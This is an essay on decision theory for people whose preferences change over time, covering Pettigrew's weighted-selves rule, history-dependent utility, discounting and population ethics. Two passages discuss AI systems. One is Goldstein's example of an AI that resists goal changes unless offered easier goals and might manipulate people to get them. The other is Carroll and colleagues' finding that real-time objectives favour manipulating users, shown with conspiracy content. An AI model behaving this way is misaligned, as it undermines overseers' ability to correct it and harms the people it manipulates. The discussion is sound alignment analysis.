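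Overall evaluations reflect how strongly people prefer an option, but they can hide disagreement about the reasons for preferring it. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, and each gives staying at home a score of 0. They don't know whether the film is a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would give the biography 3 and the drama −5, while Noni would give the biography −5 and the drama 3. Maura is 75% confident that it is the biography, and Noni is 75% confident that it is the drama. Each expects a score of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, so both want to go. But whichever film it is, their average score for it will be −1. They agree only because they have opposite beliefs about the film, and Pettigrew concludes that we should combine people's reasons before working out what the group prefers.

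He uses only the present self's beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth and a reasonable person's present beliefs already take account of her past evidence. Her other selves could complain if she used only her present values, but not if she used her best estimate of the facts.

The cinema example also shows a problem for his rule, which the philosopher Matthias Hild discovered. If we describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", Maura and Noni each score it at 1 and the cinema wins, but if we say which film it is, the cinema loses. The same can happen to one person whose values change. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. His preference for an introverted or extroverted child will shift with his beliefs about which she is. Adopting scores 2 if he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, and 0 if he includes her personality. Not adopting scores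 1 either way.

He answers by describing every outcome in enough detail to cover everything any of the person's selves will ever care about. More detail than that doesn't change any of the scores. This solves the problem in principle, but Aneri would have to list things that matter to a police officer before she becomes one.

### Putting two selves on one scale

We have assumed that a point in Aneri's figures is worth the same to both selves. We could find out where police work lies on her present scale by asking what gamble between her best and worst outcomes she would exchange for it. We could do the same with her later self, but this wouldn't tell us how the two scales compare. Pettigrew considers five ways of comparing them and rejects four.

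The economist John Harsanyi thought we can compare people by imagining being each of them. Using this method, Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self in the conservation job or her later self in the police. Pettigrew doubts this works when values change a lot. He isn't sure he could judge whether it would be worse to be himself now and lose his job or to be a parent whose child loses theirs.

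Another method gives everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. But people can then change their scores just by imagining more extreme outcomes. Suppose Michael places eating a lemon ice cream halfway between his worst and best outcomes, at 0.5. He then thinks of a torture so terrible that it is twice as far below his best outcome as the old worst one was. The ice cream's score rises to 0.75, although he likes it no more than before.

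Jacob Ross suggested a third method for comparing moral theories, which is to find two outcomes that both theories value equally and use them to line up the scales. Aneri's taste in ice cream will presumably survive police training, but eating chocolate and eating vanilla are still not suitable outcomes, because a full description of either includes her job, and her score for the job will have changed. Leaving the job out of the description doesn't help, because her later self will know that she is a police officer, so her score for eating chocolate ice cream will be her score for eating it as a police officer.

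The difference between her scores for chocolate and vanilla may stay the same. That would give the two scales a common unit but not a common zero. Bob needed only a common unit to add up changes in utility, but Aneri needs both, because her choice determines which later self she will have. Adding 5 to every score her police self gives doesn't change that self's preferences, but police work then scores 4w + 16(1 − w), so it wins whenever w is below 1/2, instead of 1/7.

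Pettigrew's preferred method, which he calls matching intervals, compares the change in one outcome's score with the difference between two scores on the old scale. Aneri now scores police work at 4 and the conservation job at 10, a difference of 6 points. If she judges that her score for police work will rise by slightly more than that, say by 7 points, her later score for it will be 11. One more such judgment, about a different outcome, determines the rest of her later scale.

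He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make these judgments. They would be easier for a serving officer who remembers her old values than for Aneri, who has to predict values she has never had. A small mistake could also change the result. If the rise is only 6 points, police work scores at most 10 and can never beat conservation.

Baqaee and Burstein would object that no choice can show which of two selves gets more utility. Pettigrew doesn't rely only on choices, because he regards the strength of a desire as a real feature of the mind that also affects how much we hope for something and how disappointed we are if we don't get it. That gives Aneri more evidence, but she still has to compare one self's disappointment with another's.

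### Why a weighted average

There are other ways to combine scores, such as taking the median. Pettigrew argues for weighted averages from the principle that a group's scores should be no further from its members' scores than necessary. Suppose Omar, Pepijn and Quentin score going to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts at 6, 9 and 3. The proposed group scores are 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts. If we plot each pair of scores as a point on a graph, raising the group's darts score from 1 to 4 moves the group's point closer to everyone's. The distance falls from 5.8 to 3.6 for Omar, from 8.2 to 5.4 for Pepijn and from 2 to 1 for Quentin.

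The weighted averages of the three people's scores are the points on and inside the triangle that joins them. Bruno de Finetti first proved that if a proposed point lies outside the triangle, another point is closer to all three people. If it lies on or inside the triangle, any move takes it further from at least one of them.

The theorem assumes that straight-line distance is the right way to measure disagreement. Pettigrew supports this with five conditions. One is that the distance between two people stays the same when they consider something new and give it the same score.

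In Aneri's case, the argument shows only that her combined score for police work should be in the range from 4 to 11. His formula uses only one score from each self in a given scenario and lets the weights differ between scenarios, and any number from 4 to 11 is a weighted average of 4 and 11. Her decision therefore depends on the weights.

### How much a later self should count

Pettigrew finds very few rational requirements on the weights. He discusses considerations a reasonable person might use to choose them, most of which concern how closely the present self is connected to past and future selves.

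Many people care less about benefits the further off they are. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares this to an illusion of perspective, in which nearby things look bigger than distant ones. Pettigrew points out that the risk of dying before the later benefit arrives, which people sometimes offer as a defence, can't explain much of this habit. Suppose someone enjoys every block of chocolate equally but would rather have one today than two in a week. To justify this by the risk of dying, he would have to think he had about a 50% chance of dying within the week.

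Pettigrew prefers Parfit's defence, on which weights can fall with distance in time, but only because our connection to later selves usually weakens.

Suppose Aneri gives each year of a long career 90% of the weight of the year before, and that her values would change after one year in the police. The year in which she keeps her present values then gets about 10% of the total weight, which is below 1/7, so she should join the police. If each year instead gets 80% of the weight of the one before, that first year gets about 20%, and she should choose conservation.

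She might also give more weight to selves whose values resemble her present ones. Without some adjustment like this, the rule can favour whatever would make her easiest to please, as maximising the running sum can. The philosopher Simon Goldstein quotes a passage in which Pettigrew raises this worry and suggests weighting selves by similarity.

Suppose Aneri gives her police self 1/(1 + d) times as much weight as her present self, where d is how many points higher her police self scores the job. With scores of 4 and 11, d is 7, so her police self gets one ninth of the total weight and police work scores about 4.8. Even if training made her score the job at 1,004, the average would still be just under 5. Under the same formula, Bob would not pay the hypnotist, because hypnosis would add less than 1 point to an option that now scores −5.

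But it would also rule out changes that many people are glad they made. Someone who now scores parenthood one point lower than staying childless could never choose to have a child, however much they would love being a parent. A penalty that increased more slowly would let them choose parenthood, but a powerful enough hypnotist could then win Bob over too.

Goldstein proposes using Pettigrew's rule to build an AI system that lets people change its goals. In his example, a system has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 point to it. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, for a total of 1,000 points. If engineers switch it to a goal on which each staple is worth 10 points, it will make 500 staples instead. That outcome is worth 500 points under its present goal and 5,000 under the new one. With equal weights, the average is 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so the system accepts the change.

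If each staple were worth only 1 point, the switch would score 500 under both goals and the system would refuse. The engineers therefore have to offer it a goal that is easier to satisfy. That gives the system a reason to seek such goals for itself, or to manipulate people into providing them. Goldstein suggests penalising either the more generous goals, as Pettigrew's similarity weights do, or actions that take a lot of effort.

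### Preferences that someone has given up

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician because she valued the emotional side of life above everything else. She recently lost this desire and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place. The question is whether what she used to want should matter to her decision.

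When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. He asked whether that desire gave him any reason to write poems once he had lost it. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's formula, Brandt's view would give every past self a weight of zero.

One possible counterexample involves Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Some people feel that he should respect his old values and not call one. Pettigrew agrees that he shouldn't, but thinks the case doesn't show whether old values matter, because Bill still holds his and fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She is fatally injured on the way home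 and asks for a priest. We are much more willing to accept her request, because her values really have changed.

Pettigrew's own argument against Brandt begins with a case involving two people. Roshni's late grandmother gave up painting and long walks to teach Roshni, and worked for years in hard manual jobs to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but she knows that her grandmother wanted her to go. It seems reasonable for her to let that decide the matter. Pettigrew goes further and argues that someone who has justly benefited from another person's sacrifices has an obligation to give that person's preferences some weight. He then applies the same principle to past selves. Blandine's earlier selves stayed at home studying while their friends went out, and without that work she would not have her university place.

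Unlike Roshni's grandmother, who died still wanting Roshni to go to university, Blandine changed her mind about music. Pettigrew answers that none of Blandine's past selves changed its mind. Each kept its values until another self took its place. This answer works only if we take literally the idea that a person is a group of selves. If Blandine is one person who has lasted through the change, the old ambition was hers and she could drop it.

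His definition of a sacrifice causes another difficulty. To prevent people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours, he counts an action as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect a reward and wouldn't get one even if everything went as intended. If the young Blandine studied so that she could support herself as a musician, she was investing in her own plan, not making a sacrifice. If she studied so that her later self could choose freely, she did make a sacrifice, but then the older Blandine can respect her wishes by choosing whatever she likes, including physics.

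Even if the obligation exists, it may not affect what she does. Suppose the band scores 10 by her old values and 3 by her new ones, and physics scores 2 and 8. With weight p on her past selves, the band scores 3 + 7p and physics scores 8 − 6p, so the band scores higher only if p is above 5/13, or about 38%. A smaller weight would still matter for someone who, like Roshni, was almost undecided.

### Weights that change as time passes

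If a person gives extra weight to whichever self is making the decision, her combined preferences can change even when each self's scores stay the same. In an example from the published version of Pettigrew's book, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities when he retires. He wants to do this now, but expects that by then he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

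Suppose the donation scores 10 by his present values and 2 by his later ones, and the portraits score 4 and 9. The donation has the higher weighted total if the younger self's weight is above 7/13, or about 54%.

| Weight on the younger self | Donation | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 7.5 |

If Fernando gives his younger self a weight of 0.7 at forty, he will sign. If he lowers that weight to 0.3 after he retires, because that self is now in the distant past, he will want to cancel. He could avoid the reversal by using a weight of 0.6 all his life. The proportions between the weights must never change, which is the condition from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem applied to selves instead of dates.

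Equal weights would also be stable, but Fernando would then choose the portraits at forty, although he cares far more about the charities. Pettigrew argues that rationality can't require equal weights because they risk this kind of alienation, in which people feel cut off from their own decisions. He accepts that combined preferences will often reverse, and denies that being open to exploitation is a fault in itself.

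### What the rule leaves open

Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses the same case to question how much practical help the rule gives. Pettigrew thinks that Fernando should sign. Burri points out that the rule doesn't imply this, because it requires only that the weights add up to 1. With the scores above, a weight of 0.7 leads to the donation and a weight of 0.3 to the portraits, and the rule allows both.

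Pettigrew can add that Fernando has more in common with his present self than with his retired one. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits and expects to prefer the charities when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this too, since it allows any number of further considerations, but that also means it doesn't settle what Fernanda should do.

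The rule does exclude some choices. If Aneri's later self would score police work at only 9, no weights could justify giving up a conservation job that scores 10. Burri accepts that the rule can check decisions people have already reached by other means, but finds this disappointing for a book that aims to help people decide. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that decision theory can do much better.

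Strohmaier, reviewing Pettigrew in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021, thinks that preferences about one's own preferences deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them. Pettigrew doesn't let them decide the matter because they would then override everything else the person values. But they could still help to set the weights. If Aneri wishes she valued conformity less, she has a reason to give less weight to the self she would be as a police officer, and Fernando's kind of similarity doesn't capture that reason.

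Pettigrew took his title from Krister Bykvist's 2006 paper *Prudence for Changing Selves*, which he says comes closest to his own project. Bykvist asks what is prudent, or in a person's own interest, which can differ from what she should do overall. Fernando's donation may be the right choice even if the portraits would be better for him. A weighted average of everything his selves care about doesn't separate the two questions, because his concern for other people counts in the same way as his concern for himself.

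Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend a rival view called time-slice rationality, on which what it is rational for someone to do at a moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. She may learn from or care about her past and future preferences, just as she may with other people's, but she isn't irrational if she doesn't. So Blandine can study physics without giving any weight to her old ambition. Aneri should choose conservation unless she already cares enough about her later self's satisfaction to make police work better by her present values.

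Pettigrew also treats selves much like separate people, and he agrees that rationality places few limits on how to weigh them. But he thinks a person's other selves have something like a moral claim on her, even if she doesn't care about them now. He also objects that if her present self always decided alone, she could adopt new values only if doing so served her old ones.

A defender of time-slice rationality can reply that most people's present values already include a wish to be happy later. If Aneri's score of 4 for police work already reflects how content she would become, then averaging it with her later self's 11 counts that contentment twice. To avoid this, Pettigrew has to leave each self's concern for the others out of its scores. Aneri would then have to estimate how much she would value police work now if she didn't care whether she would enjoy it later.

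## Utility that depends on history

Bob still likes films after 14 June, but the way he scores them is itself puzzling. PlatypusNinja points out that, because Bob gets 10 points for each film, part of his total depends mostly on history and hardly at all on the present state of the world.

Valuing history differs from valuing memories, which are part of the present state. In PlatypusNinja's post, if a hypnotist convinces Bob that he has watched ten billion films, Bob will write a hundred billion points in his logbook. But Bob wanted to watch films, not to remember watching them, so the hypnotist hasn't given him much that he wants.

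Suppose Bob has seen 30 films and kept the ticket from each. The table shows his film score after each of three events, depending on what he gives 10 points for.

| 10 points for | Hypnotist adds false memories | Hypnotist erases his memories | Fire burns his tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each film he has seen | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Each film he remembers seeing | 100 billion | 0 | 300 |
| Each ticket he owns | 300 | 300 | 0 |

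Memories and tickets exist now, so someone who knew everything about Bob and his flat today could work out those scores, but the films he has seen may have left no trace.

If Bob values having seen films, the hundred billion in his logbook is incorrect. The hypnotist changed Bob's estimate of his score but not the score itself, so Bob can be wrong about how well he has done by his own standards. He has no reason to pay for the false memories, even if he knows that tomorrow's logbook will delight him, but he does have a reason to see a film he is certain to forget overnight.

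A utility function is history-dependent if it gives different scores to some pair of histories that end in the same state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) illustrates this with sports. Only the result matters in chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, while in gymnastics, figure skating and diving it matters how the athlete got there.

The definition depends on what we include in the state. If we add a counter for films seen, Bob's film score becomes a property of the present state again. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a general method that treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same situation and the agent would rank all its possible plans the same way after both. Bob doesn't need the counter to make decisions, because at a flat +10 his past films never affect what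 he should do next. If a third film in one week bored him, the state would have to record how many he had seen that week. The number of states needed can be infinite.

### When a history's value is a sum over its periods

Bob's fixed +10 lets us score his film-going by adding up the utility of each day. Whether we can do this for other preferences depends on a condition called separability. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains this condition using flats that differ in size, location and monthly rent.

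Preferences over flats are weakly separable if, whenever two flats differ in only one respect, their ranking doesn't depend on the other respects. For example, you might prefer a rent of £400 to £500 whatever the size and location. Preferences are strongly separable if the same holds when the flats differ in several respects. Suppose you prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach when both cost £500, but prefer the beach flat when both cost £400. This violates strong separability, because your ranking of size and location together depends on the rent. It doesn't violate weak separability, because the flats differ in two respects.

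In 1960, Gérard Debreu proved that complete and transitive preferences over such lists can be represented by a sum of one number per item essentially if and only if the preferences are strongly separable. The theorem requires at least three items that matter, and a further technical condition if there are uncountably many combinations. The items can also be days. If someone cares only about pleasure, and her ranking of what happens on some days never depends on what happens on the others, the value of her history is a sum over days.

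Many ordinary preferences fail this test. Someone may like a glass of wine now and then but not every day, so whether she wants wine on Thursday depends on whether she had it on Wednesday. One response is that "wine" and "no wine" leave out part of what she cares about, and that we can describe each day more fully by including whether she had wine the day before. If wine scores +1 after a dry day and −1 after a day with wine, and a day without wine scores 0, the value of the week is again the sum of its daily scores. A week with wine on days 2, 4 and 5 scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a week with wine on days 2, 4 and 6 scores 3.

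But the new descriptions depend on one another. If she skips the wine on day 4, day 5 changes from "wine after a day with wine" to "wine after a dry day", so we can't vary one day and hold the next fixed. Debreu's theorem assumes every combination is possible. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that histories generally break this assumption, because each step has to begin where the last one ended. They therefore use stronger axioms.

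### Axioms for adding up rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh begin with the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent can compare any two gambles, and its comparisons are transitive. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order. An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. But when the outcomes are histories, the axioms alone allow each history to have any utility, so the agent's best choice today could depend on everything that has happened to it.

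Three further axioms, each stronger than the one before, give the scores more structure.

| Axiom | In plain terms | Value of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The route to the present state doesn't affect the ranking of what could come next | A reward for each step, plus a multiplier on the value of everything after it |
| Additivity | The agent can judge each part of a history separately, and by the same amount whatever came before | The sum of the rewards |
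| Path-obliviousness | Apart from where the agent starts, only where it ends up matters | The final state's score minus the first state's |

If an agent satisfies path-obliviousness, all but two terms in its running sum cancel, as they did for Bob's stamp entries before he changed his mind. His film entries satisfy additivity but not path-obliviousness, because an evening at the cinema can add to the sum while leaving everything else unchanged.

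Memorylessness sounds as if it should be enough for a simple sum, but it isn't. Suppose Bob can have a heavy dinner worth 6 or a light one worth 5 before a film worth 10. The heavy dinner makes him drowsy, which halves the value of the film. The heavy dinner followed by the film scores 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11, and the light dinner followed by the film scores 15. Memorylessness still holds, because he prefers better films to worse ones after either dinner. Additivity fails, because if the value of the evening were a simple sum, a better dinner could only improve it. (If we include his drowsiness in the state, we can give the film a lower reward whenever he is drowsy, and a sum works again.)

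With additivity, the agent's preferences determine everything about the rewards except their unit. The zero is fixed because adding a positive constant to the reward at every step would favour longer histories. The stage sum also needed a fixed zero to compare lives of different lengths.

However, the axioms don't justify Bob's logbook, because they apply to one set of preferences over whole histories. Bob's preferences on 13 June and his preferences on 14 June could each satisfy additivity, but this gives no reason to add rewards from the first set to rewards from the second.

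Pitis has a more basic doubt about ranking histories. He thinks it is unclear whether we should compare what happened or what could have happened. Suppose Bob cycles home at night without lights and arrives safely. His ride was as good as one with lights if we score only what happened, but worse if we consider what could have happened. Pitis's axioms therefore apply to plans carried out from a given state, with the risks still unresolved. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler, because there are far fewer finite histories than possible plans.

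His 2019 paper also shows that sums with a fixed discount rate can fail in simple cases. An agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the agent can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns scores to four routes that include jumps. No combination of fixed rewards for each step and a single discount rate can reproduce all seven scores. With a rate of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four routes with jumps imply that the low path is worth −30 and the middle one −20, which puts them in the wrong order. Pitis therefore derives a more flexible rule, in which the discount depends on the state and the action. The discount can exceed 1, so that the next step counts for more than the current one, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

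### Goals with different time preferences

An agent's preferences can also depend on the past even when none of its separate goals does. In the Procrastinator's Peril, the agent's best plan was to play for one day and then work forever. The agent is in the same state every morning, so it can't follow this plan using a fixed rule based only on its present state, and has to know something about the past.

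Pitis proves in his 2023 paper that this is a general problem. He assumes that the agent's preferences, both overall and for each goal, rank plans by expected utility and are dynamically consistent. He also assumes that if two plans are equally good for every goal, the agent is indifferent between them. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that the agent's overall value for a plan must be a weighted sum of the plan's values for each goal.

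With two goals, write V_1 and V_2 for the value of the plan from tomorrow onwards, γ_1 and γ_2 for their discount factors, and w_1 and w_2 for their weights. Today, the agent values tomorrow onwards at

w_1 γ_1 V_1 + w_2 γ_2 V_2.

Tomorrow it will use the same weights, so it will value the same plan at w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2. To be consistent, today's value must be tomorrow's value multiplied by some single discount factor γ:

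γ (w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2).

The two expressions agree for every possible plan only if γ_1 and γ_2 both equal γ. In the example, the discount factors are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so no γ can equal both.

Pitis recommends carrying the weights forward from day to day, which avoids the problem by letting them depend on the past. If we keep the reward for work at 0.3 and discount everything at 0.9, the reward for play is 0.5 on the first day, about 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. Play has the higher reward only on the first day, so the agent plays once and then works. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each goal, not its whole history. After thirty days of work or play, there are more than a billion possible histories.

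Pitis says the result arises because the agent must keep track of past play, so that repeated play goes unrewarded. In this example, though, the agent needs to know only the date, because the weights change the same way whether it played or worked. It would need a record of its actions if the discount factors depended on them.

The problem disappears if all the goals have the same discount factor. Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct discount factor for everyone. Sidgwick's view that all times matter equally would suggest one. If there isn't a correct one, the result affects any agent that serves several people, such as a household robot working for a couple in which one partner is more patient than the other.

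### Habits that look like new tastes

Habits are a simple case of the past affecting present enjoyment. Suppose someone's enjoyment in each period is her consumption minus half of what she consumed in the previous period, and she consumed nothing before the first period. Over three periods, she can consume either 4, 6 and 8 or 8, 6 and 4.

| Consumption | Enjoyment in each period | Total |
|---|---|---|
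| 4, 6, 8 | 4, 4, 5 | 13 |
| 8, 6, 4 | 8, 2, 1 | 11 |

She consumes 18 units in total on both paths, but she enjoys the rising path more. In the middle period, the same 6 units give her 4 points after a low start and only 2 after a high one. The same formula covers both paths, though an observer who saw only the middle period might think her tastes had changed.

The rising path in the table scores higher because of where the account stops, not because improvement itself adds utility. Each unit she consumes adds 1 point in that period and subtracts half a point in the next, except in the last period, which has no next period to subtract from. Her total is therefore half of everything she consumes plus half of what she consumes in the last period. The path 6, 4, 8 also scores 13, although it doesn't rise steadily. If she consumes 5 in a fourth period, the two paths in the table tie at 14, because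 the one that had ended on 8 leaves her with a stronger habit to satisfy.

In this version, her habit changes how much she enjoys a period but not what she would choose within it, since each extra unit adds 1 point whatever she consumed before. With diminishing returns, the habit can change her choices too. Suppose her enjoyment from coffee is √(cups today − half of yesterday's cups). It is her last day, she has had 6 cups, and she can have either a seventh or a biscuit worth 0.3. If she had 4 cups yesterday, the seventh adds √5 − √4, or about 0.24, so she takes the biscuit. If she had 8, it adds √3 − √2, or about 0.32, so she takes the coffee. Her choice changes as if she had come to like coffee more, but her utility function is the same in both cases.

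In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to extend this kind of explanation much further. As Pettigrew describes it, they set out to explain addiction and the effects of advertising while holding that people have "stable tastes". People usually explain both by changes in what someone values. If explanations like theirs always worked, Bob would have had one utility function all along, and his problem would disappear.

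### One fixed function for a changing person

Pettigrew calls the general version of this idea the Unchanging Utility Solution. He illustrates it with a friend who offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday. Pettigrew prefers lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate on Fridays, so he should obviously ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating throughout the week, and only the flavour that gives him the most pleasure changes. Similarly, someone who swaps pounds for dollars when the exchange rate moves still values what the money can buy.

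We can then score a whole week with a single function, "give me what I like at the time", which never changes. Suppose lemon gives him 8 points on Monday and 5 on Friday, and chocolate gives him 6 on Monday and 9 on Friday. Lemon on Monday and chocolate on Friday scores 17, and the reverse order scores 11.

Pettigrew's brother once made the opposite mistake as a joke. When Pettigrew told him he might learn to like broccoli, he replied that he didn't want to, because then he would eat it, and he hated it.

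The same method works for any change of preference, at least on paper. Write θ_t for a person's tastes at time t, and R_θ for the scores that someone with tastes θ gives to each step. If a history h includes a record of the person's tastes, we can define

U*(h) = R_{θ_0}(step 0) + R_{θ_1}(step 1) + R_{θ_2}(step 2) + …

U* is one fixed function over histories, but it is real-time evaluation in a different notation, so it has the same consequences. It assigns Bob 200 points for collecting 100 stamps and throwing them away, and about 20,000 points a day once a hypnotist has made him love breathing.

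These consequences are harder to accept when the change concerns values. Suppose a woman campaigns against the death penalty and expects to support it in ten years' time. Over the next twenty years, her country could abolish it for good, or abolish it now and restore it when she changes her mind. If each year scores +1 when the law matches the values we judge by and −1 when it doesn't, the totals are:

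| | By her values at the time | By her present values |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish for good | 0 | 20 |
| Abolish, then restore | 20 | 0 |

She would reject the first column today, because she wants the state to stop killing people, not to have whatever laws she approves of. But "no executions, whatever I come to think" is also a fixed function over histories. An unchanging function can therefore describe her aims either way, but she still has to decide which one to use. The decision is easy for ice cream, because he presumably wants a flavour only if he still likes it when it arrives.

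Pettigrew considers a similar difficulty in the case of Aneri, who is choosing between a career in conservation and one in the police. It is hard to name anything she values throughout both careers, except getting what she prefers or endorses at the time. We could object that this only restates the problem, because what she prefers still changes. Pettigrew answers that she can reach a definite decision by scoring each moment by how far it satisfies her preferences then, but he objects that this decision can be wrong.

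His first example is Chinara, a friend of the novelist Cheragh. During the years it took her to write a novel, she would strongly want to have finished one, but half-written pages would give her no satisfaction. Once the book was done, she would no longer care about having written it. She would never have what she wanted while she wanted it, so she would get no points for writing under U*. But it seems perfectly rational for her to work every day towards what she then values most.

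We could instead let each of her selves score the whole history, including its end. If she writes for three years and her self in each year gives 5 points to a life with a finished novel, writing it scores 15 in total. Pettigrew does not object to this version, because adding up the scores of her different selves is a special case of his own rule.

Pettigrew also objects that U* gives no weight to Aneri's present values when a career would change them. Police work would score 11 by her later values and conservation 10 by the values she has now, so U* ranks police work higher, however different a person she would become. He asks what it would mean to value something if you would accept any change in your values that made them easier to satisfy.

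The philosopher Sarah Moss suggested another defence of using a single utility function. Aneri's present utilities could already include how much weight she wants to give her past and future values, which would leave no problem to solve. Pettigrew accepts this reply for anyone who thinks that a utility function merely represents a person's preferences, but he holds that utilities measure something real in the mind. On his view, Aneri has "local" values, which change over time, and needs to work out a separate set for making decisions. Calling that separate set her utility function doesn't tell her how to derive it from her local values.

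### Whose evaluation counts

Designers of AI systems face the same question when they add a person's tastes to the state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* discusses, in an appendix, a proposal to replace the separate reward functions for each cognitive state with a single function that takes the cognitive state as an input.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a utility function that depends on history can mean two things. If the function scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, it is the real-time objective, which often favours manipulating people. If it leaves open whose preferences to use, the designer still has to choose.

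Even the real-time version requires a choice between scoring each step by the preferences held at its start and scoring it by those held at its end. When the system first shows a man conspiracy theories, he starts the step with his natural preferences and ends it with altered ones. The step scores −100 by the first set and +100 by the second. Showing him the theories for ten steps therefore scores 800 by his preferences at the start of each step and 1,000 by those at the end. Both scoring methods are functions of the enlarged state.

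A single number for each step also leaves out what a person in one cognitive state thinks about being in another. Someone who isn't being manipulated may be horrified by the prospect of being happily manipulated later. Carroll and colleagues keep a separate reward function for each cognitive state partly so that a designer can take such judgments into account.

They also prove that a designer can always rewrite a chosen objective as a fixed reward. The state records the whole history, and the reward is zero until the final step, when it equals the objective's score for the complete history. This works for all eight objectives they compare, including those that lead to opposite behaviour. Being able to rewrite a problem with changing preferences as one with fixed preferences is therefore not evidence for any particular objective.

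Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true reward function that their changing answers reveal only poorly. Even if such a function exists, finding it would require either a complete model of how people's answers go wrong or answers from people who are perfectly informed and unbiased. Carroll and colleagues don't expect designers to have either.

### Can a function over histories be wrong?

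If a utility function can depend on anything in a history, it can fit any behaviour. For an agent that always does the same thing in the same state, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assign +1 to the action it takes in each state and −1 to any other. For an agent whose behaviour depends on its past, we can assign 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to all others.

For example, the 80p that Bob lost to the stamp dealer was well spent if his function gives him a point for buying the stamp and then paying the dealer to take it away. If we accept functions like that, nobody ever makes a mistake or changes their mind, and we learn nothing about Bob from the claim that his utility function stayed fixed. Such functions are also useless for prediction, because no two complete histories are alike, so past choices would give no information about future ones. Pitis similarly argues that machines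 can't learn anything about what people want without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences.

The habit formula, however, can be tested. With its one adjustable number set at a half, it implies that 6 units are worth exactly 2 points less after 8 units than after 4, so it would be wrong if her enjoyment fell by 3 points. The axioms for summed rewards also rule out some choices once we have fixed what the state includes. But anyone can protect a theory by adding to the state whenever the theory fails, as we did with the wine and the drowsy evening. Both additions are reasonable because people do tire of wine and get sleepy after large meals. They would be less reasonable if the only evidence for them were the choices they were meant to explain.

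A reward function that merely copies an agent's behaviour also misrepresents how much different outcomes matter. On the +1 and −1 scheme, for example, a butler who always serves tea at four would lose 2 points whether he served it at five past four or burned down the house. He presumably cares far more about avoiding the fire. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh require preferences that allow us to compare any two ways of behaving, so a function that identifies only the best one isn't enough.

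Choices made in advance provide another test. On Monday, Pettigrew orders chocolate for Friday, which is what someone would do if he valued the same pleasure all week. Fernando, who expects to lose interest in charity, wants to bind himself now to donating part of his pension. If he always valued getting what he wanted at the time, he would leave his retired self free to decide what to do with the money.

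Bob fails this test as well. On 13 June he planned to spend the next day at a stamp fair, but if he had a fixed function that rated stamps lower from the 14th, he would have planned to go to the cinema from the start. We could still describe him with a single function by giving him points for planning the trip and more points for cancelling it. But we would have done the same if he had planned to see a film and then gone to the fair.

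## Groups whose membership changes

PlatypusNinja's post uses Bob to lead up to the case of governments. A government that acts for its citizens can add their utility functions together. The sum gains a term whenever somebody is born and loses one whenever somebody dies, so a group's preferences can change even if no member changes their mind.

PlatypusNinja criticises two goals that such a government might adopt. A total utilitarian government maximises the sum of its constituents' utilities, and PlatypusNinja claims that it will keep creating people until all of them are miserable. An average utilitarian government maximises the mean, which gives it a reason to kill off the least happy. PlatypusNinja attributes both results to the same mistake, which is that the government changes the number of its constituents and therefore the function it is trying to maximise.

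The post proposes "delta utilitarianism" instead, in which the government works out at each decision how much each option would benefit or harm its constituents, and ignores their utility totals. One commenter took this to include people the decision would create, and objected that it was then just total utilitarianism with everyone's starting utility reset to zero. PlatypusNinja replied that the new people explicitly don't count. Delta utilitarianism therefore applies present-function evaluation to a group, by adding up the gains and losses of the people who exist when the government decides, scored by the preferences they hold at that time.

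This rule doesn't recommend killing the unhappy, because they exist when the government decides and their loss counts. As a commenter complained, it gives no way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The examples below assume that everyone's well-being is on one scale, where 0 is a life no better or worse than not existing.

### The repugnant conclusion

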